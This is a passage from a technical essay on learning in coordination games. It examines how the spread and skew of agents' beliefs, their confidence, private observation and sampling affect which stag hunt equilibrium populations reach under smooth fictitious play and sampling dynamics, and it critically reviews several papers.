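The result depends on the common observation and the common λ. Hu and colleagues give an example without common observation, in which agents A and B adjust only to each other, as do C and D, so nothing pulls A's belief towards C's. The learning rule also matters. Under Cross learning, in which an action becomes more likely in proportion to the payoff it has just earned, agents who start with different habits do not converge on the same one. Studies of Q-learning, in which agents keep a running estimate of what each action pays, also found that differences generally persist. But Hu,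 Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, found that differences do fade under smooth regret matching, in which agents favour the actions that would have served them better in the past. The variance falls in proportion to the inverse square of time, again in every game.

### The equation for the mean belief

As in ordinary fictitious play, learning slows as evidence accumulates. We can remove the slowing factor 1/(λ + t + 1) by measuring time differently. Let τ = ln[(λ + t + 1)/(λ + 1)], so that τ rises by about 0.7 whenever the total evidence doubles. The mean belief then follows

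dm/dτ = x̄ − m,

that is, mean response minus mean belief. The variance becomes V·exp(−2τ), where V is the starting variance. λ has dropped out. In continuous time, it determines how many rounds the process takes but has no influence on where the process ends.

With two villages, there are two such equations. The mean belief about the first village moves towards that village's average play, which depends on its members' beliefs about the second village. If both villages start with the same distribution of beliefs, they stay alike and one equation is enough.

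It remains to express x̄ in terms of beliefs. If everyone held the mean belief, the mean response would be P(m), where P is the logit rule. When beliefs differ, it is the average of P over all of them. Near the mean, P(q) is approximately

P(m) + P′(m)(q − m) + ½P″(m)(q − m)².

Averaged over the population, the middle term vanishes, because distances above and below the mean cancel. The squared distance averages to the variance, which leaves

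dm/dτ ≈ P(m) − m + ½P″(m)·V·exp(−2τ).

P″ measures how the logit curve bends. Below the threshold the curve bends upwards, so agents who are more optimistic than average raise the rate of stag hunting by more than equally pessimistic agents lower it. In the low-threshold game at precision 10, moving from a belief of 0.3 to 0.4 raises the probability of hunting stag by 0.61, while moving from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.25. Above the threshold the curve bends downwards, so spread in beliefs reduces stag hunting, which is why the divided population did worse.

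Hu and colleagues stop at this second-order formula, on the grounds that higher moments of the distribution usually matter little. The model also allows an exact version. Since every distance from the mean shrinks by the same factor, the distribution keeps its shape and only slides and narrows. If D is an agent's distance from the mean at the start, her belief at time τ is m + D·exp(−τ), and

dm/dτ = average of P(m + D·exp(−τ)) − m.

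The figures for the worked example below come from this exact average, because the second-order formula overshoots when beliefs are widely spread.

### A population that starts at 0.30

Hu and colleagues simulated the low-threshold game at precision 10 with λ = 10, using two populations of 1,000 agents each and averaging the results over 100 runs. They drew starting beliefs from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and narrows as its two parameters grow. Beliefs in hare followed Beta(280, 120) in the narrow case and Beta(14, 6) in the wide case. Both have a mean of 0.7, so the mean belief in stag is 0.30. The variance is about 0.0005 in the narrow case and 0.01 in the wide one, so beliefs in stag typically lie within 2 percentage points of the mean in the narrow populations and within 10 points in the wide ones.

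Populations with a narrow spread of starting beliefs ended at H,H, and those with a wide spread ended at S,S. A numerical solution of the continuity equation gave the same two outcomes. The average starting belief was the same in both cases, but agents in the wide populations ended up earning nearly 4 each, and agents in the narrow ones about 1.

The mean responses in the first round show where the two cases part.

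| Starting beliefs in stag (mean 0.30) | Share above the threshold of 1/3 | Mean response |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.30 | 0% | 0.27 |
| Variance 0.0005 | 7–8% | 0.29 |
| Variance 0.01 | 35% | 0.37 |

When the average agent expects 30% of the other population to hunt stag and beliefs have no dispersion, only 27% of agents hunt stag, so beliefs fall. With the narrow distribution, 29% hunt stag, which is still below the expected 30%. With the wide distribution, 37% do, because over a third of agents already believe that stag is the better choice and act on that belief. The other population then sees more stag hunting than it expected on average, so the average belief rises.

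Applying the update rule round by round to very large populations shows how quickly the paths separate.

| Rounds played | Narrow: mean belief | Narrow: mean response | Wide: mean belief | Wide: mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.29 | 0.300 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.28 | 0.307 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.21 | 0.339 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.09 | 0.413 | 0.85 |

Chance differences between samples do not explain the result. With 1,000 agents drawn from the wide distribution, the starting mean typically differs from 0.30 by about 0.003, and the wide populations would still climb if they started at 0.297.

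### How a temporary push has a permanent effect

By round 10, the standard deviation in the wide populations has halved, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The spread can determine the final state even though it disappears.

This happens because the process can settle in two places even without dispersion. At precision 10, the boundary between them is a shared belief of about 0.306. The starting mean of 0.300 is just below that, on the side that leads away from S,S. In the wide populations, the first round alone raises the mean to 0.307. If all disagreement vanished then, the populations would still reach S,S, only more slowly. Dispersion has to last only until the mean crosses the boundary, because after that the ordinary feedback between beliefs and play is enough.

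When λ is very small, starting beliefs count for almost nothing, and after one round everyone believes whatever they have just seen. Everyone then believes 0.37 in the wide populations and 0.29 in the narrow ones. Neither kind of population has any disagreement left, but their beliefs are on opposite sides of 0.306.

We can also calculate roughly how far a given spread moves the boundary. Let y be the distance of the mean belief from 0.306. For small distances, the second-order equation becomes

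dy/dτ = r·y + c·exp(−2τ),

where r = P′ − 1 is the rate at which the population moves away from the boundary, about 5.4 here, and c = ½P″V is the strength of the push at the start. The solution grows upwards if the starting distance plus c/(r + 2) is positive, and downwards if it is negative. Dispersion therefore lowers the boundary by about c/(r + 2). For the narrow populations, c is about 0.019, so the boundary drops by 0.0026 to roughly 0.303, and a start at 0.300 misses it by a little. Repeating the exercise with the exact average puts the variance needed to tip a start of 0.300 somewhere between 0.001 and 0.002. That is a standard deviation of 3 to 4.5 percentage points, well short of the wide case.

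The same formula shows that a fading push can move the boundary only by a finite amount, so it changes the outcome only for populations that start near the boundary. Hu and colleagues chose a starting mean just 0.006 below the boundary, where a small amount of dispersion makes a large difference.

### Other starting points

To see how common such reversals are, Hu and colleagues mapped the basins of attraction for starting variances of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 in both populations, with the precision lowered to 5. Each point on a map is a pair of starting means, one for each population, and its colour shows which equilibrium the populations reach. The basin of S,S grows with each increase in variance.

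At this precision, when the variance is 0 and the starting means are equal, noise alone puts the boundary at a belief in stag of about 0.265. Dispersion lowers the boundary further.

The maps are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because Hu and colleagues computed them from the second-order equation instead of simulating agents. As printed, the equation treats an agent's beliefs in stag and in hare as if they varied independently, but the two always sum to 1. Including the missing term would make the dispersion effect in the low-threshold game 1.8 times as large. However, the full second-order formula overstates the effect when beliefs are widely dispersed. For a mean belief of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1, it gives a mean response of about 1.3, although the share of a population hunting stag cannot exceed 1.

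The outer edges of the last map also come from applying the equation to populations that cannot exist. Beliefs between 0 and 1 with mean m can have a variance of at most m(1 − m), so a variance of 0.1 is impossible when the mean is below about 0.11 or above about 0.89.

The maps use λ = 0. In the round-by-round model, this value would make starting beliefs meaningless because the weights would sum to zero. It doesn't affect the maps, because λ does not change the outcome in continuous time.

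A larger gap in the evidence is that Hu and colleagues ran all of these tests on one stag hunt, in which S,S is both the better and the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the high-threshold game, the same kind of spread can carry a population away from S,S. The later work on regret matching adds little on this point. Hu and colleagues suggest that differences among agents may influence which equilibrium a population reaches, but at the precision they used, their stag hunt has only one quantal response equilibrium, in which about 2% hunt stag, so every population ends there however its members start. Their battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, has three equilibria. For that game, they waited until the variance reached zero, then read the outcome from a map for populations without dispersion.

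### What the theorems cover

Hu and colleagues prove that disagreement dies out and that play converges to quantal response equilibria in certain networks. They don't prove which equilibrium a coordinating population reaches or how that depends on the variance of starting beliefs, and their evidence on equilibrium selection is numerical.

The proof for coordination games starts with a network in which each population holds a single belief. It uses a quantity that always rises as beliefs change. For two populations, this quantity is the expected payoff if both play as the other expects, plus a bonus for randomness, which gets smaller as precision grows. Because the quantity always rises, beliefs cannot cycle and must approach the quantal response equilibria. In the low-threshold game at precision 10, the quantity has one peak near S,S and another near H,H, with a saddle point between them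 at 0.306.

This argument requires that the two players in a match always receive the same payoff. The stag hunt doesn't meet this condition, since a mismatch pays 0 to one player and 2 to the other. But choices depend only on the difference between a player's own two options, so we can subtract 2 from both payoffs a player can get against a stag hunter without changing anyone's choices. The low-threshold game then pays both players 2 for S,S, 1 for H,H and nothing for a mismatch, so the theorem applies. Hu and colleagues also reach this conclusion by combining their results with an earlier proof by Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins that covers almost all games with two players and two actions.

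For more than two populations, the proof requires a star-shaped network, in which one central population plays against several others that do not play each other. The two-population case is the smallest such network. Coordination in general networks is harder to analyse, and computer scientists have shown that even finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises can be computationally hard.

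Dispersion enters in the last step. It adds a term to the mean-belief equation that shrinks in proportion to exp(−2τ), so the equation approaches the one for a single shared belief. Hu and colleagues then apply a theorem by Horst Thieme about systems whose equations approach a fixed limit over time. Under the theorem's conditions, such a system either converges to an equilibrium of the limiting equation or ends up among several equilibria linked in a loop. The rising quantity rules out a loop. This step does not need the second-order approximation, because the exact average also approaches P(m) as the distribution narrows.

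The proof does not show which peak the populations reach. While beliefs remain dispersed, the mean belief need not move uphill on the landscape defined for a single shared belief, which is how populations with widely spread beliefs cross the pass between peaks.

### Networks of opposed interests

Dispersion has no such lasting effect when the populations compete in a weighted zero-sum network, where their payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed positive weight, always sum to zero. Hu and colleagues prove that smooth fictitious play then converges to the same quantal response equilibrium whatever the starting beliefs, even if the underlying game has infinitely many Nash equilibria.

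The argument relies on a quantity that always falls. It is a weighted sum, across populations, of the gap between the payoff from a population's best noisy response and the payoff it would get by playing as its neighbours expect. The sum is zero only when all expectations are correct. Because it is strictly convex, it has only one minimum, so there is no other minimum that a temporary push could reach.

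Hu and colleagues tested this on five populations in a line, playing versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first population always shows heads and the last always shows tails. Each of the other three gains 1 for matching the next population and loses 1 for differing from it, and gains 1 for differing from the previous population and loses 1 for matching it. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which the second and fourth populations show tails and the middle population can mix heads and tails in any proportion.

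Hu and colleagues varied the middle population's starting beliefs about its two neighbours and ran 100 simulations for each setting, with the same precision, λ and population size as in the stag hunt. The middle population always ended up showing heads half the time. Because choice is noisy, its neighbours still show heads occasionally, and they do so equally often when the middle population mixes evenly. Neither heads nor tails then has an advantage for the middle population, so the logit rule gives exactly one half. Any other mixture would make one neighbour show heads more often than the other and give the middle population a reason to change.

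## When dispersion helps the better equilibrium and when it hurts

In the one stag hunt that Hu and colleagues tested, spreading out the starting beliefs led populations to the better equilibrium. They conclude that early disagreement "helps select highly desirable equilibria". They don't derive the direction of the effect in either version of their work, but it follows from their model in a few steps. The direction depends on the threshold q*, not on which equilibrium is better for the players.

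### The direction of the effect

Take two agents whose beliefs lie the same distance d above and below the mean belief m. In both example games the payoff difference between S and H is 3(q − q*), so we can write the logit rule as

P(m) = ½ + ½t, with t = tanh[3β(m − q*)/2].

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so t is negative below the threshold and positive above it. If T = tanh(3βd/2), the average probability that the two agents hunt stag is

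½ + ½t × (1 − T²)/(1 − t²T²).

The last fraction is 1 when d is zero and lies between 0 and 1 otherwise. When d is not zero, the pair's average response is therefore closer to one half than the response of two agents who both hold the mean belief. In the low-threshold game at precision 10, two agents at 0.30 hunt stag with probability 0.27, while a pair at 0.20 and 0.40 averages 0.45. A population whose beliefs are spread symmetrically around the mean consists of such pairs, so the same holds for the whole population.

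Dispersion thus moves a population towards an even split between the two actions, and the risk-dominant action is by definition the best reply to an even split. If beliefs are spread symmetrically around q*, exactly half the population hunts stag, as with a shared belief at q*, so the mean belief rises in the low-threshold game and falls in the high-threshold game.

Dispersion itself makes a difference slightly further from q*. In the low-threshold game at precision 10, the boundary for a shared belief is 0.306. Below q*, symmetric dispersion raises the response, so a population with dispersed beliefs and a mean of 0.306 sees more stag hunting than it expected, and its mean belief rises. Between q* and one half, at least half the population hunts stag, so the mean keeps rising. Above one half, a very wide spread can temporarily hold the response below the mean belief, but the mean cannot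 fall back through one half because at least half the population still hunts stag there. Once the spread fades, the ordinary feedback takes the population to S,S.

When two populations start alike, every starting point that leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium without dispersion still leads there with symmetric dispersion, and so do some that would otherwise lead to the other equilibrium. If q* is exactly one half, as when hunting hare yields 2.5 against a stag hunter and 1.5 against a hare hunter, symmetric dispersion does not change which equilibrium they reach, because the boundary stays at one half whatever the spread.

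Dispersion has a similar effect to noise, which also enlarges the risk-dominant equilibrium's basin. At a mean of 0.30, each agent in Hu and colleagues' wide populations has a precision of 10, but the population as a whole responds like one with a shared belief and a precision of about 5. Unlike noise, the extra randomness from dispersion disappears as beliefs converge.

### The same spread in the high-threshold game

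In terms of choices, the high-threshold game is the low-threshold game with S and H swapped, so a mean belief in stag of 0.70 in one corresponds to 0.30 in the other. We can therefore get the results of rerunning Hu and colleagues' simulation in the high-threshold game, with the same precision, λ and two spreads, by subtracting each earlier figure from 1.

When everyone starts with a belief of 0.70, 73% hunt stag in the first round, which is more than they expected. With the narrow spread, 71% hunt stag, which still raises the mean belief. With the wide spread, about 63% do, and the mean belief falls.

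| Rounds played | Narrow: mean belief | Narrow: mean response | Wide: mean belief | Wide: mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.71 | 0.700 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.713 | 0.79 | 0.661 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.91 | 0.587 | 0.15 |

Populations with a narrow spread of starting beliefs converge to S,S, where each agent earns nearly 4. Those with a wide spread converge to H,H, where each earns about 2. About 65% of the agents in the wide populations start out believing that stag is the better choice. They still end up hunting hare because the other 35% hunt hare from the start, and the average agent had expected only 30% to do so.

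### What the published evidence supports

In Hu and colleagues' game, S,S is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, so the simulations show dispersion favouring an equilibrium that both criteria already favoured. They do not show it overcoming risk dominance, although Hu and colleagues describe the result as a move from the risk-dominant equilibrium to the payoff-dominant one.

The two kinds of numerical evidence also differ in reliability. The simulations that start at a mean of 0.30 apply the logit rule to each agent's own belief, and the solution of the continuity equation averages the rule over the whole distribution. Neither uses an approximation in the variance, so the reversal at that starting point is solid. The maps of the basins of attraction come from the second-order formula, whose accuracy is easy to check at the simulations' starting point.

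| Mean response in the first round, mean belief 0.30 | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average over all agents | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Second-order formula, written in one belief variable | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Second-order formula as printed | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Formula extended to the third and fourth moments | 0.29 | −0.60 |

The formula is accurate for the narrow spread and inaccurate for the wide one. Hu and colleagues ignore the higher moments (averages of the third and higher powers of the distance from the mean) because their coefficients shrink in the expansion and because beliefs between 0 and 1 make high powers small. But at precision 10, each further derivative of the logit curve brings in another factor of 30, which outweighs both effects. Adding terms makes the approximation worse, and the fourth-order version gives a negative probability. The approximation works when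 the spread is small compared with the range of beliefs over which agents switch from mostly hare to mostly stag, and the wide distribution is about three times too broad for that.

The maps use a lower precision, 5, which makes the formula more accurate, but they also use variances of up to 0.1, which reduce its accuracy by more. The direction they show is still right for populations that start alike, because the pairing argument above does not depend on the formula. When the two populations start on opposite sides of the threshold, dispersion raises stag hunting in one and lowers it in the other, so the argument does not directly show which equilibrium dispersion favours. For those starts, only the maps support the claim that it favours S,S.

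### How close to the boundary a population must start

We can shift the whole wide distribution downwards and apply the update rule round by round to see how far the effect extends beyond the published starting point. Populations with that spread still reach S,S from a mean of 0.285 but not from 0.275, so the boundary drops from 0.306 to about 0.28. A linear estimate based on the second-order formula puts the boundary near 0.26, a shift roughly twice as large.

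A standard deviation of 10 percentage points therefore changes which equilibrium the population reaches when the starting mean is in a band about 2.5 points wide. In the high-threshold game, the corresponding band runs from 0.694 to about 0.72. Outside these bands, populations with and without dispersion reach the same equilibrium, though possibly at different speeds.

### Skewed and polarised beliefs

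The pairing argument needs a symmetric distribution. When the distribution is skewed, variance alone does not determine whether dispersion helps or hurts. Hu and colleagues report that the third and higher moments did not change where populations ended up in their experiments, but these moments can change the outcome when the skew is strong. The following populations all play the low-threshold game at precision 10, with a mean belief of 0.32. The last two have the same standard deviation, 0.18.

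| Starting beliefs in stag | Share hunting stag in the first round | Final equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.32 | 40% | S,S |
| Half at 0.14, half at 0.50 | 50% | S,S |
| 90% at 0.26, 10% at 0.86 | 19% | H,H |

In the third population, a few agents with high beliefs raise the average, while nearly everyone else is below the threshold q*. Agents expect 32% to hunt stag on average, but 19% do, so beliefs fall and the population ends at the equilibrium that is neither risk-dominant nor better. When choice is fairly precise, beliefs rise if the share of agents above q* is larger than the mean belief and fall if it is smaller. With a symmetric spread and a mean close to q*, that share is close to one half, which is why the rule could be stated in terms of risk dominance.

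All-or-nothing beliefs have the largest variance possible for a given mean, yet the average belief barely moves at first. If 30% of agents are certain of stag and 70% are certain of hare, almost exactly 30% hunt stag, so the mean response nearly equals the mean belief. Meanwhile, both groups' beliefs drift towards the mean. If agents chose exact best replies, the outcome would depend on which group's beliefs crossed the threshold q*. Only the group on the opposite side of q* from the mean can cross, so everyone ends up hunting hare if the mean is below q* and stag if it is above. The boundary is then q*, as it is without dispersion.

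Noise makes a small difference, because some pessimists start to hunt stag before their beliefs reach the threshold. At precision 10 in the low-threshold game, the boundary for all-or-nothing beliefs lies between 0.28 and 0.29. The boundary for the wide distribution is about the same, although all-or-nothing beliefs have some twenty times the variance.

The population split evenly between certain optimists and certain pessimists also ends at S,S in the low-threshold game, although it began with 50% hunting stag, compared with 99% in the population with a shared belief. With λ = 10, the pessimists take about 20 rounds to reach a belief of one third. In the high-threshold game, the optimists' belief falls below two thirds after about the same time, and the population ends at H,H.

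### Differences that remove an equilibrium

In all these cases both equilibria remain possible, and dispersion only affects which one a population reaches. But differences among people can also leave only one equilibrium. *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* (Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann, 2000) argues that models with identical agents exaggerate how often several equilibria exist. A change of expectations can move a whole population of identical people at once, but if people differ, too few may find it worthwhile to follow.

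Herrendorf and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama. Each person chooses once, at the start of working life, between agriculture, which pays everyone the same, and manufacturing, which pays more the more people work there. People differ in how productive they would be in manufacturing. They look ahead and choose the sector with the higher expected lifetime income, rather than learning from past play as in fictitious play. Herrendorf and colleagues then spread out the distribution of productivity while keeping one chosen division of the workforce as a possible resting point.

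When people are similar enough, that resting point is unstable and others exist beside it. Different expectations can then each prove correct from the same starting division of the workforce. With more diversity, the path near that resting point is unique, though other resting points may remain. With enough diversity, it is the only resting point and the economy reaches it from any start. For the resting point to be stable, one more percentage point of the workforce in manufacturing must attract, through higher pay, less than one further point. A wider spread of productivity helps because it leaves fewer people close to indifferent.

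The equilibrium is unique everywhere only if we also assume that some people are productive enough to choose manufacturing even if nobody else does, and that others are unproductive enough to choose agriculture even if everybody else is in manufacturing. Without such people, a sector can hold the entire workforce simply because everyone expects it to.

The same logic applies to a stag hunt in which players differ in how much they value a hare, and so in their thresholds. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly over a range of w on either side of 1/3, and that players choose exact best replies. If w is below 1/3, every threshold is between zero and one, so H,H and S,S are both equilibria. If w is slightly above 1/3, a few players hunt stag even when they are sure that nobody else will. This leads the players with the next lowest thresholds to hunt stag too, and so on until everybody does,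 so S,S is the only equilibrium. With thresholds centred on 2/3, the same spread means that a few players always hunt hare, and H,H becomes the only equilibrium. In this example, differences in payoffs favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, as symmetric dispersion of beliefs does, but they do so from every starting point.

All agents in the model of Hu and colleagues have the same payoffs. An agent who hunts stag because she is certain others will stops once she has seen enough of them hunt hare, so she can start a cascade only before then. A player with a threshold below zero, by contrast, hunts stag whatever she expects others to do.

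*On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities* (Ciccone and Costain, 2004) limits how far the result of Herrendorf and colleagues extends. Strategic complementarities exist when an action becomes more attractive as others do more of it. Ciccone and Costain show that payoff differences reliably weaken this feedback only when choices are bounded and the differences are large enough to leave most people unresponsive to others. With a yes-or-no choice, feedback can also be very strong when many people have similar thresholds, and spreading the thresholds out removes this very strong feedback. But if the share of responsive people stays fixed, any change in the distribution that lowers the feedback at some points raises it at others.

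When people choose how much to do instead of whether to do it, a wider spread can turn a single equilibrium into several. In one example, people choose how many hours to work in manufacturing, and hours rise more than proportionally with productivity. Spreading out productivity around the same average then raises average hours at every level of participation by others, enough to add equilibria.

This last objection does not apply to the stag hunt, because the stag hunt is a yes-or-no choice, but a different one does. Ciccone and Costain doubt that real differences are often large enough, and ask whether many holders of a currency would keep it if they knew for sure that others were successfully attacking it. The equivalent in the stag hunt is a hunter who waits for the stag knowing that she will wait alone.

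They also point out that "more heterogeneous" has no single meaning. Two equal groups at opposite extremes have a larger variance than an even spread between the extremes, yet each member is identical to half the population. They therefore consider a second measure, which counts a population as homogeneous if many of its members are at nearly the same point. On that measure, a population with all-or-nothing beliefs is extremely homogeneous, which fits with its huge variance having so little effect.

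Uniqueness can also arise when players differ in what they know or whom they meet. For games with strategic complementarities, Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* presents the arguments for this in one framework. It covers games in which players lack some information, games in which they interact only with neighbours, and games in which strangers meet at random. When players lack some information, the differences can come from private signals that give each player her own evidence, whereas all agents in the model of Hu and colleagues see the same evidence.

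## Agents who differ in confidence, experience or sample size

In the model of Hu and colleagues, all agents hold their starting beliefs equally firmly and see the same evidence. Real groups include both veterans and newcomers, and most people see only what happens in their own interactions. These differences can change which equilibrium a group reaches or, in some cases, stop it from settling on either.

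### Confidence as imagined evidence

Prior strength, which Hu and colleagues call λ, is the number of past observations that a starting belief is worth, and here it can differ between agents. An agent with weights of 1 on stag and 2 on hare believes that the other player will hunt stag with probability 1/3, and so does an agent with weights of 10 and 20. If both then see the other player hunt stag three times, the first agent's belief rises to 4/6, or about 0.67, and the second's to 13/33, or about 0.39.

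If agents choose exact best replies and everyone sees the average play of a large population, prior strength affects only how long the process takes. If more than a share q* of agents start with beliefs above q*, they see more than q* of the population hunting stag and keep doing so themselves. The others see the same evidence and eventually join them. If the share is below q*, everyone likewise ends up hunting hare.

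With noisy choice, agents' confidence in their beliefs can affect which equilibrium the population reaches. Suppose that a quarter of the agents in the low-threshold game are certain that others will hunt stag and are slow to revise that belief, while the rest start out certain that others will hunt hare but revise their belief easily. The easily swayed agents see a quarter of the population hunting stag, so their belief that others will hunt stag climbs towards 0.25. At precision 10, an agent with a belief of 0.25 hunts stag about 8% of the time. This adds to the stag hunting that everyone sees, so the easily swayed agents' beliefs rise further, and the population reaches S,S.

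We can calculate how many agents must start out certain of stag for this to happen at precision 10, assuming they keep playing stag until the agents with weaker beliefs have settled.

| Who holds their belief firmly | Low-threshold game | High-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Those certain of stag | 20% | 55% |
| Everyone equally | 28–29% | 71–72% |
| Those certain of hare | 45% | 80% |

The average starting belief in stag equals the share of agents who are certain of it. In the low-threshold game, an average of 0.25 is therefore enough to reach S,S if the optimists hold their beliefs more firmly, but an average of 0.40 is too low if the pessimists do.

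### Learning only from one's own matches

Fudenberg and Takahashi assume in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* that agents see only their own matches. Agents who start with identical beliefs then come to differ through luck. An agent with a prior strength of 10 and a belief of 0.30 moves to 0.36 if her first partner hunts stag and to 0.27 if he hunts hare. In the low-threshold game, those beliefs lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

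Private evidence alone can change the outcome. The following figures are for large populations playing the low-threshold game at precision 10, with every agent starting at exactly 0.30.

| Rounds played | Share hunting stag, everyone sees the average | Share hunting stag, each sees only her partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 21% | 33% |
| 5 | 15% | 36% |

These populations end at H,H with common evidence but at S,S with private evidence, because luck then creates the spread in beliefs that the model of Hu and colleagues has to assume at the start. The variance due to luck eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, more slowly than the variance due to different starting beliefs, which falls in proportion to 1/t². In the high-threshold game, populations that start at 0.70 end at H,H through the same mechanism.

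Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that beliefs nevertheless agree in the long run. With two populations that play each other, this holds for any population size, because all members of one population draw their partners from the same pool. In a single population of M agents, any two agents' pools differ by one member, because nobody meets herself. Let K be the steepest slope of the response curve. Two agents' probabilities of choosing stag differ by at most K times the difference in their beliefs, so the evidence they see differs, on average, by at most K/(M − 1) times that difference. If this factor is below 1, which means M > K + 1, the evidence differs less than the beliefs did, and beliefs converge.

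In the example games, K is three quarters of the precision, so at precision 10 it is 7.5 and nine agents are enough. The condition also suffices when two agents at a time meet at random, so that some gain experience faster than others.

The condition is stricter than necessary for a coordination game with two actions. An agent who is more optimistic than her neighbour hunts stag more often, and since she never meets herself, she sees slightly less stag hunting than the neighbour does. This difference pulls their beliefs together in a group of any size. In games where players gain by choosing differently, the same effect pushes beliefs apart. Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated such a game with K = 3.5. In groups of three, the beliefs of the most and least optimistic agents still differed by about 0.46 after 10,000 periods, and running the simulation ten times longer made little difference.

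The condition must be stronger when agents meet some partners more often than others. A measure of how little two agents' sets of partners overlap replaces the term 1/(M − 1). This measure is 1 if they have no partners in common, and the proof then requires K to be below 1, which means a precision below about 1.3 in the example games. For people who deal only with their neighbours, the theorem therefore does not apply unless their choices are close to random.

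### One confident agent against three

To see how prior strength affects the outcome, Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated groups of four agents playing a pure coordination game, which pays 1 if both players choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. In each period, two agents met at random and chose by the logit rule with precision 7. Three agents started with a weight of 1 on A and none on B, so they were sure of A at first but would be undecided after meeting a single B. The fourth started with all her weight on B. The simulations varied the size of that weight, with 1,000 runs of 10,000 periods for each value.

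When the fourth agent's prior was worth three or four observations, the group settled on A. At about 15 observations, the two outcomes were equally likely, and with stronger priors the group tended to settle on B, even though the average belief in A started at 75%. In at least 99.9% of runs, all four agents ended up assigning the same action a probability above 0.9.

The fourth agent had less influence when all four agents saw the outcome of every match. When its prior was worth 15 observations, the group settled on A in about 60% of runs, and the two outcomes became equally likely only when it was worth about 30. A match between two of the A agents strengthened everyone's belief in A. When the fourth agent met one of them, the two onlookers saw one A and one B and still leaned towards A.

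The result depends on the small size of the group. Each A agent meets the fourth agent in a third of her matches, so if the fourth agent never switched to A, an A agent would see A at most two thirds of the time. An A agent who expects A two thirds of the time chooses it 91% of the time, so the A agents see A in only 61% of their matches, and their belief in A keeps falling until they switch to B. The group ends up at B if this happens before the fourth agent has seen about as many As as her prior is worth. In a large population with the same mix, the weak agents would meet firm ones in only a quarter of their matches. Their belief in A would settle at about 0.71, and the firm agents would eventually switch to A too.

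The simulations also show how belief learning differs from imitation. Under replicator dynamics, which model imitation, the initial share of agents playing each action determines what follows. In these groups, the first choices were almost the same whether the fourth agent's prior was worth 4 observations or 40, but the outcomes were very different.

### Replying to a few observed choices

Some agents keep no long record. A newcomer, for example, may ask two acquaintances what they do and act on the answers. *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection* (Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux, 2015) models a large population of such agents. From time to time, each agent observes the current choices of k random members and switches to the best reply to that sample.

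With samples of two in the low-threshold game, a single stag is enough to make S the better reply, because one half is above 1/3. An agent hunts hare only if both people she observes do. If a share x of the population hunts stag, an agent who reconsiders chooses stag with probability 1 − (1 − x)², and the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = 1 − (1 − x)² − x = x(1 − x).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so the population reaches S,S from any start with some stag hunters. Their share rises from 1% to 99% in the time the average agent takes to reconsider about nine times.

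In the high-threshold game, an agent hunts stag only if both people she observes do. If a share x of the population hunts stag, the probability of that is x², which is less than x when x is between 0 and 1. The share of stag hunters therefore falls, and the population reaches H,H from any start with at least some hare hunters. Unless everyone starts on the same action, the threshold alone decides the outcome.

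These populations are an extreme case of dispersed beliefs. A sample of two gives an agent a belief of 0, 1/2 or 1. These beliefs average x across the population. Their spread fades in fictitious play, but here it persists because agents keep drawing new samples.

Oyama and colleagues state the general result in terms of p-dominance, an idea from Morris, Rob and Shin. An action is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever at least a share p of the population plays it. The smaller the p, the stronger the property. At p = 1/2 it is risk dominance, and at p = 0 the action is best whatever others do. S is p-dominant for every p above 1/3 in the low-threshold game and for every p above 2/3 in the high-threshold game. If an action is 1/k-dominant and everyone takes samples of k, with k at least 2, the action is the best reply whenever it appears at least once in a sample. It therefore spreads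 from any starting point where somebody uses it.

With larger samples, the starting point matters again. In the low-threshold game, a sample of four with one stag favours hare, so an agent hunts stag only after seeing at least two stags. The population reaches S,S if more than about 23% of agents start by hunting stag, and H,H if fewer do. With samples of three, a single stag gives the two actions equal expected payoffs, so the outcome depends on how agents break ties. If they toss a coin, the population reaches S,S from any mixed start.

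*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) adds the logit rule to these samples. In a two-action coordination game, the outcome is unique at every noise level exactly when the risk-dominant action's threshold is at most 1/k, where k is the sample size. As noise vanishes, this unique outcome approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium. Osawa's worked example, which has the same payoff differences as the low-threshold game, has one outcome for samples of one, two or three, and several for larger samples when noise is small.

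Oyama and colleagues show that a 1/2-dominant action takes over if more than two thirds of agents each sample two others, even if the rest know exactly what the population is doing. For a 1/4-dominant action, it is enough for 37% of agents to sample four others.

### When sample sizes differ, neither action may win

In all the cases so far, everyone ends up always or nearly always choosing the same action. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, show that a population can instead remain split between the two actions. They first prove that this cannot happen if everyone takes samples of the same size and that size is more than one, because there is then at most one mixed resting point, and it is unstable.

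A stable split requires both poorly informed and well-informed agents. Suppose one equilibrium is risk-dominant and all agents take samples smaller than 1 divided by the threshold of the risk-dominant action, which means samples of one or two in the example games. If at least some agents observe more than one person, there is always a range of shares for which giving that share of agents much larger samples creates a stable mixed state.

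The low-threshold game makes this easy to calculate. Let a share α of agents sample two others, and let the rest know x exactly. While x is below 1/3, the informed agents hunt hare, and all the stag hunting comes from the others:

dx/dt = α[1 − (1 − x)²] − x = x[α(2 − x) − 1].

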